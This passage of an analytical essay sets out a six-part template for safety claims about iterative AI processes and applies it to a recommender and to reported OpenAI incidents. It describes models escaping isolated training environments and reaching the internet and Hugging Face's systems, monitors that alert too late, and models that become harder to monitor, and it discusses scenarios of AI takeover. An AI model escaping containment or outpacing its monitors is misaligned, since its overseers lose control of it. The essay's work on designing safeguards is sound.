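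The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a safe run could still produce a model that is unsafe to deploy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly fills this gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Both documents describe the company's own rules, and its own managers hold the vetoes. The same blogger, thezvi, welcomes the vetoes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but would extend them to the board and technical staff. He would also count every attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up.

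### Six things to write down

These methods suggest that a safety claim about a process has to describe the state, meaning everything that one step passes on to the next, and list the permitted changes. It also has to name an invariant, which is Leveson's safety constraint with the added requirement that it hold after every change. The claim must give evidence that each permitted change preserves the invariant, as induction over versions requires. Since this evidence may be wrong, the claim must also specify a signal that would show failure and a response that someone has agreed to carry out.

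The publisher's claim about the recommender could look like this:

| Component | The recommender |
|---|---|
| State | The program, the partisan-post filter, the click predictor, the stored clicks and the readers' opinions |
| Permitted changes | Sunday's retraining may change the program's learned parameters and add the week's clicks to the store. The filter and the predictor stay frozen |
| Invariant | On any day, at most 30 per cent of the posts shown are partisan, as the editors would label them |
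| Evidence | The filter limits posts that it labels partisan to 25 per cent. Before each release, editors check 600 of the unlabelled posts that the new version would show, and reject the version if 30 or more are partisan |
| Signal | Every day, editors label 400 randomly chosen posts that readers saw. A count of 117 or more partisan posts, or no count at all, raises the alarm |
| Response | Within an hour, the publisher restores the last version without an alarm. Clicks on the faulty version's posts stay out of the training data, and retraining stops until someone finds the cause |

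The filter's limit is below 30 per cent because the filter misses some partisan posts. If it labels a quarter of all posts partisan, and one in 15 of the rest is also partisan, the total is 25 + 75/15 = 30 per cent. At that rate, the expected number of partisan posts in a random sample of 600 unlabelled posts is 40. A version with that rate or a higher one would have fewer than 30 in the sample less than 5 per cent of the time, so it would rarely pass.

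The editors have to repeat this check for every version, because if partisan posts attract clicks, retraining will favour the ones the filter misses. Some bad versions will still pass, about two a year if every version is exactly at the limit of one in 15, so the claim also includes a daily count. That count raises the alarm on about 99 days in 100 when 35 per cent of the posts are partisan, two days in three at 30 per cent, and three days in 100 at 25 per cent. The publisher has to accept a false alarm every month or so to catch small violations within a few days.

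Writing the claim down also shows how narrow it is. It would allow the publisher to show one group of readers only partisan posts as long as everyone else saw few. To rule that out, the publisher would need an invariant for each reader and much larger samples. The claim doesn't limit how far opinions may shift either. Adding such a limit would require a signal for opinions, perhaps a regular survey.

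### What the claim itself holds fixed

This claim also fixes some things in advance. The table assumes that retraining never touches the filter, that the editors' idea of "partisan" stays the same, and that nobody revises the list of permitted changes. If any of these assumptions fails, the claim fails too, much as a static diagram does when the agent gains a new link.

Every argument has to hold something fixed, and some things are easier to hold fixed than others. A publisher can keep the filter out of the retraining program's reach and test that restriction, but it has no similar way to stop readers from changing their habits or to stop retraining from changing the program's behaviour.

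Even enforced limits can fail. The model that got past OpenAI's network restrictions in September did so because of a configuration mistake. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with stronger safeguards and no internet access. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. A safety claim should therefore state the assumptions it depends on and how the developer will respond if each one proves false, as in OpenAI's plan to pause affected runs.

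This doesn't help with assumptions that nobody thought to write down. Barrett and colleagues concede that no method of hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards. The blogger thezvi has a similar worry about how OpenAI's guidelines list risks, and doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The choice of measure can also cause problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become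 much more capable without reaching the limit that triggers a new safety argument, unless OpenAI's other proposed tests caught the change.

### Alarms that come too late

A signal is useful only if the response can come before the harm. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI has since added a central off switch called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that it stops a model within 35 seconds once a person or an automated monitor triggers a stop. On these figures,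 the whole response could take about an hour.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face with its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in that case. But OpenAI designed these monitors after the attack, so the replay is a weak test of how they would handle a new one. In the September incident, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. By then the model was already on the internet, and an attack that took ten minutes would have been over.

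The recommender has a slower version of the same problem. The publisher can restore last week's program in an hour and delete the clicks it no longer trusts, but it can't restore the opinions that readers held before a bad week. Those opinions are part of the state, so the restored program will serve readers whose opinions have changed since it last ran.

The best reply is to match the safeguard to the speed of the failure. Developers can leave failures to a monitor if they unfold slowly and someone can reverse them. For the others, the claim has to rest on limits that prevent the failure. OpenAI moved in this direction when it barred frontier training runs from the live internet. It also made Control Room block all requests to its models whenever the switch itself stops working, so a missing signal has the same effect as an alarm. (The table treats a missing count in the same way.)

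The monitor can also get worse as the process continues. InfoCom reports that OpenAI found models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first capability limit to focus on this problem. A safety claim about a long process therefore needs a test of the monitor, such as planting known failures in each new version and counting how many it catches.

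### Experts who imagined different futures

The list of six components assumes that people can agree on what they are trying to prevent. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It describes an October 2026 event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where Conitzer's working group had to specify when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list of conditions. The others were sceptical too, but they filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

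Their conditions varied widely. Some participants wanted fewer security flaws in the world's computers, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition was that the resulting AI must not take over most of the universe with space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

Conitzer suspects that the participants had different scenarios in mind. Some may have imagined a much stronger version of present AI that still acts mainly through computers. Others may have pictured AI that runs factories and robots in the physical world but reasons in ways people can follow. A more extreme possibility is AI that understands the world so differently that people could not grasp its decisions even if it tried to consult them. He compares this to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or to Turkey.

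The group also had to settle what counts as recursive self-improvement. Conitzer doubts that having people approve every step would make a process much safer, because their approval might not mean much. Judges who decide on bail may already hesitate to overrule a simple program that labels someone high-risk, and it would be much harder to reject a step that a superhuman AI argues is safe. The same concern applies to any process claim whose response relies on a human veto, since a veto is a safeguard only if the person is able to disagree.

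Conitzer gives one person's account of one group, which was sceptical from the start, but the problem he describes affects actual policy. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". People who imagine different outcomes will disagree about when that condition is met.

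The six components could still make such disagreements easier to find. Someone who wants better computer security and someone who worries about space probes would write down different states and invariants, and could see where they disagree. Developers could also make a claim that covers only the mildest scenario and stops applying if the system starts to act outside it, for example by directing physical equipment on its own. That would work only if someone could detect the change in time.

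The reply fails for AI that people cannot understand, because nobody could state an invariant in terms that apply to what it does or tell whether a signal meant failure. Developers might leave these judgements to an AI system that does alignment research, but Conitzer points out that building this system would then be the last alignment work people do. He doubts they could do it well without a clear idea of the scenarios they fear, and he wants that clarity before anyone proceeds.
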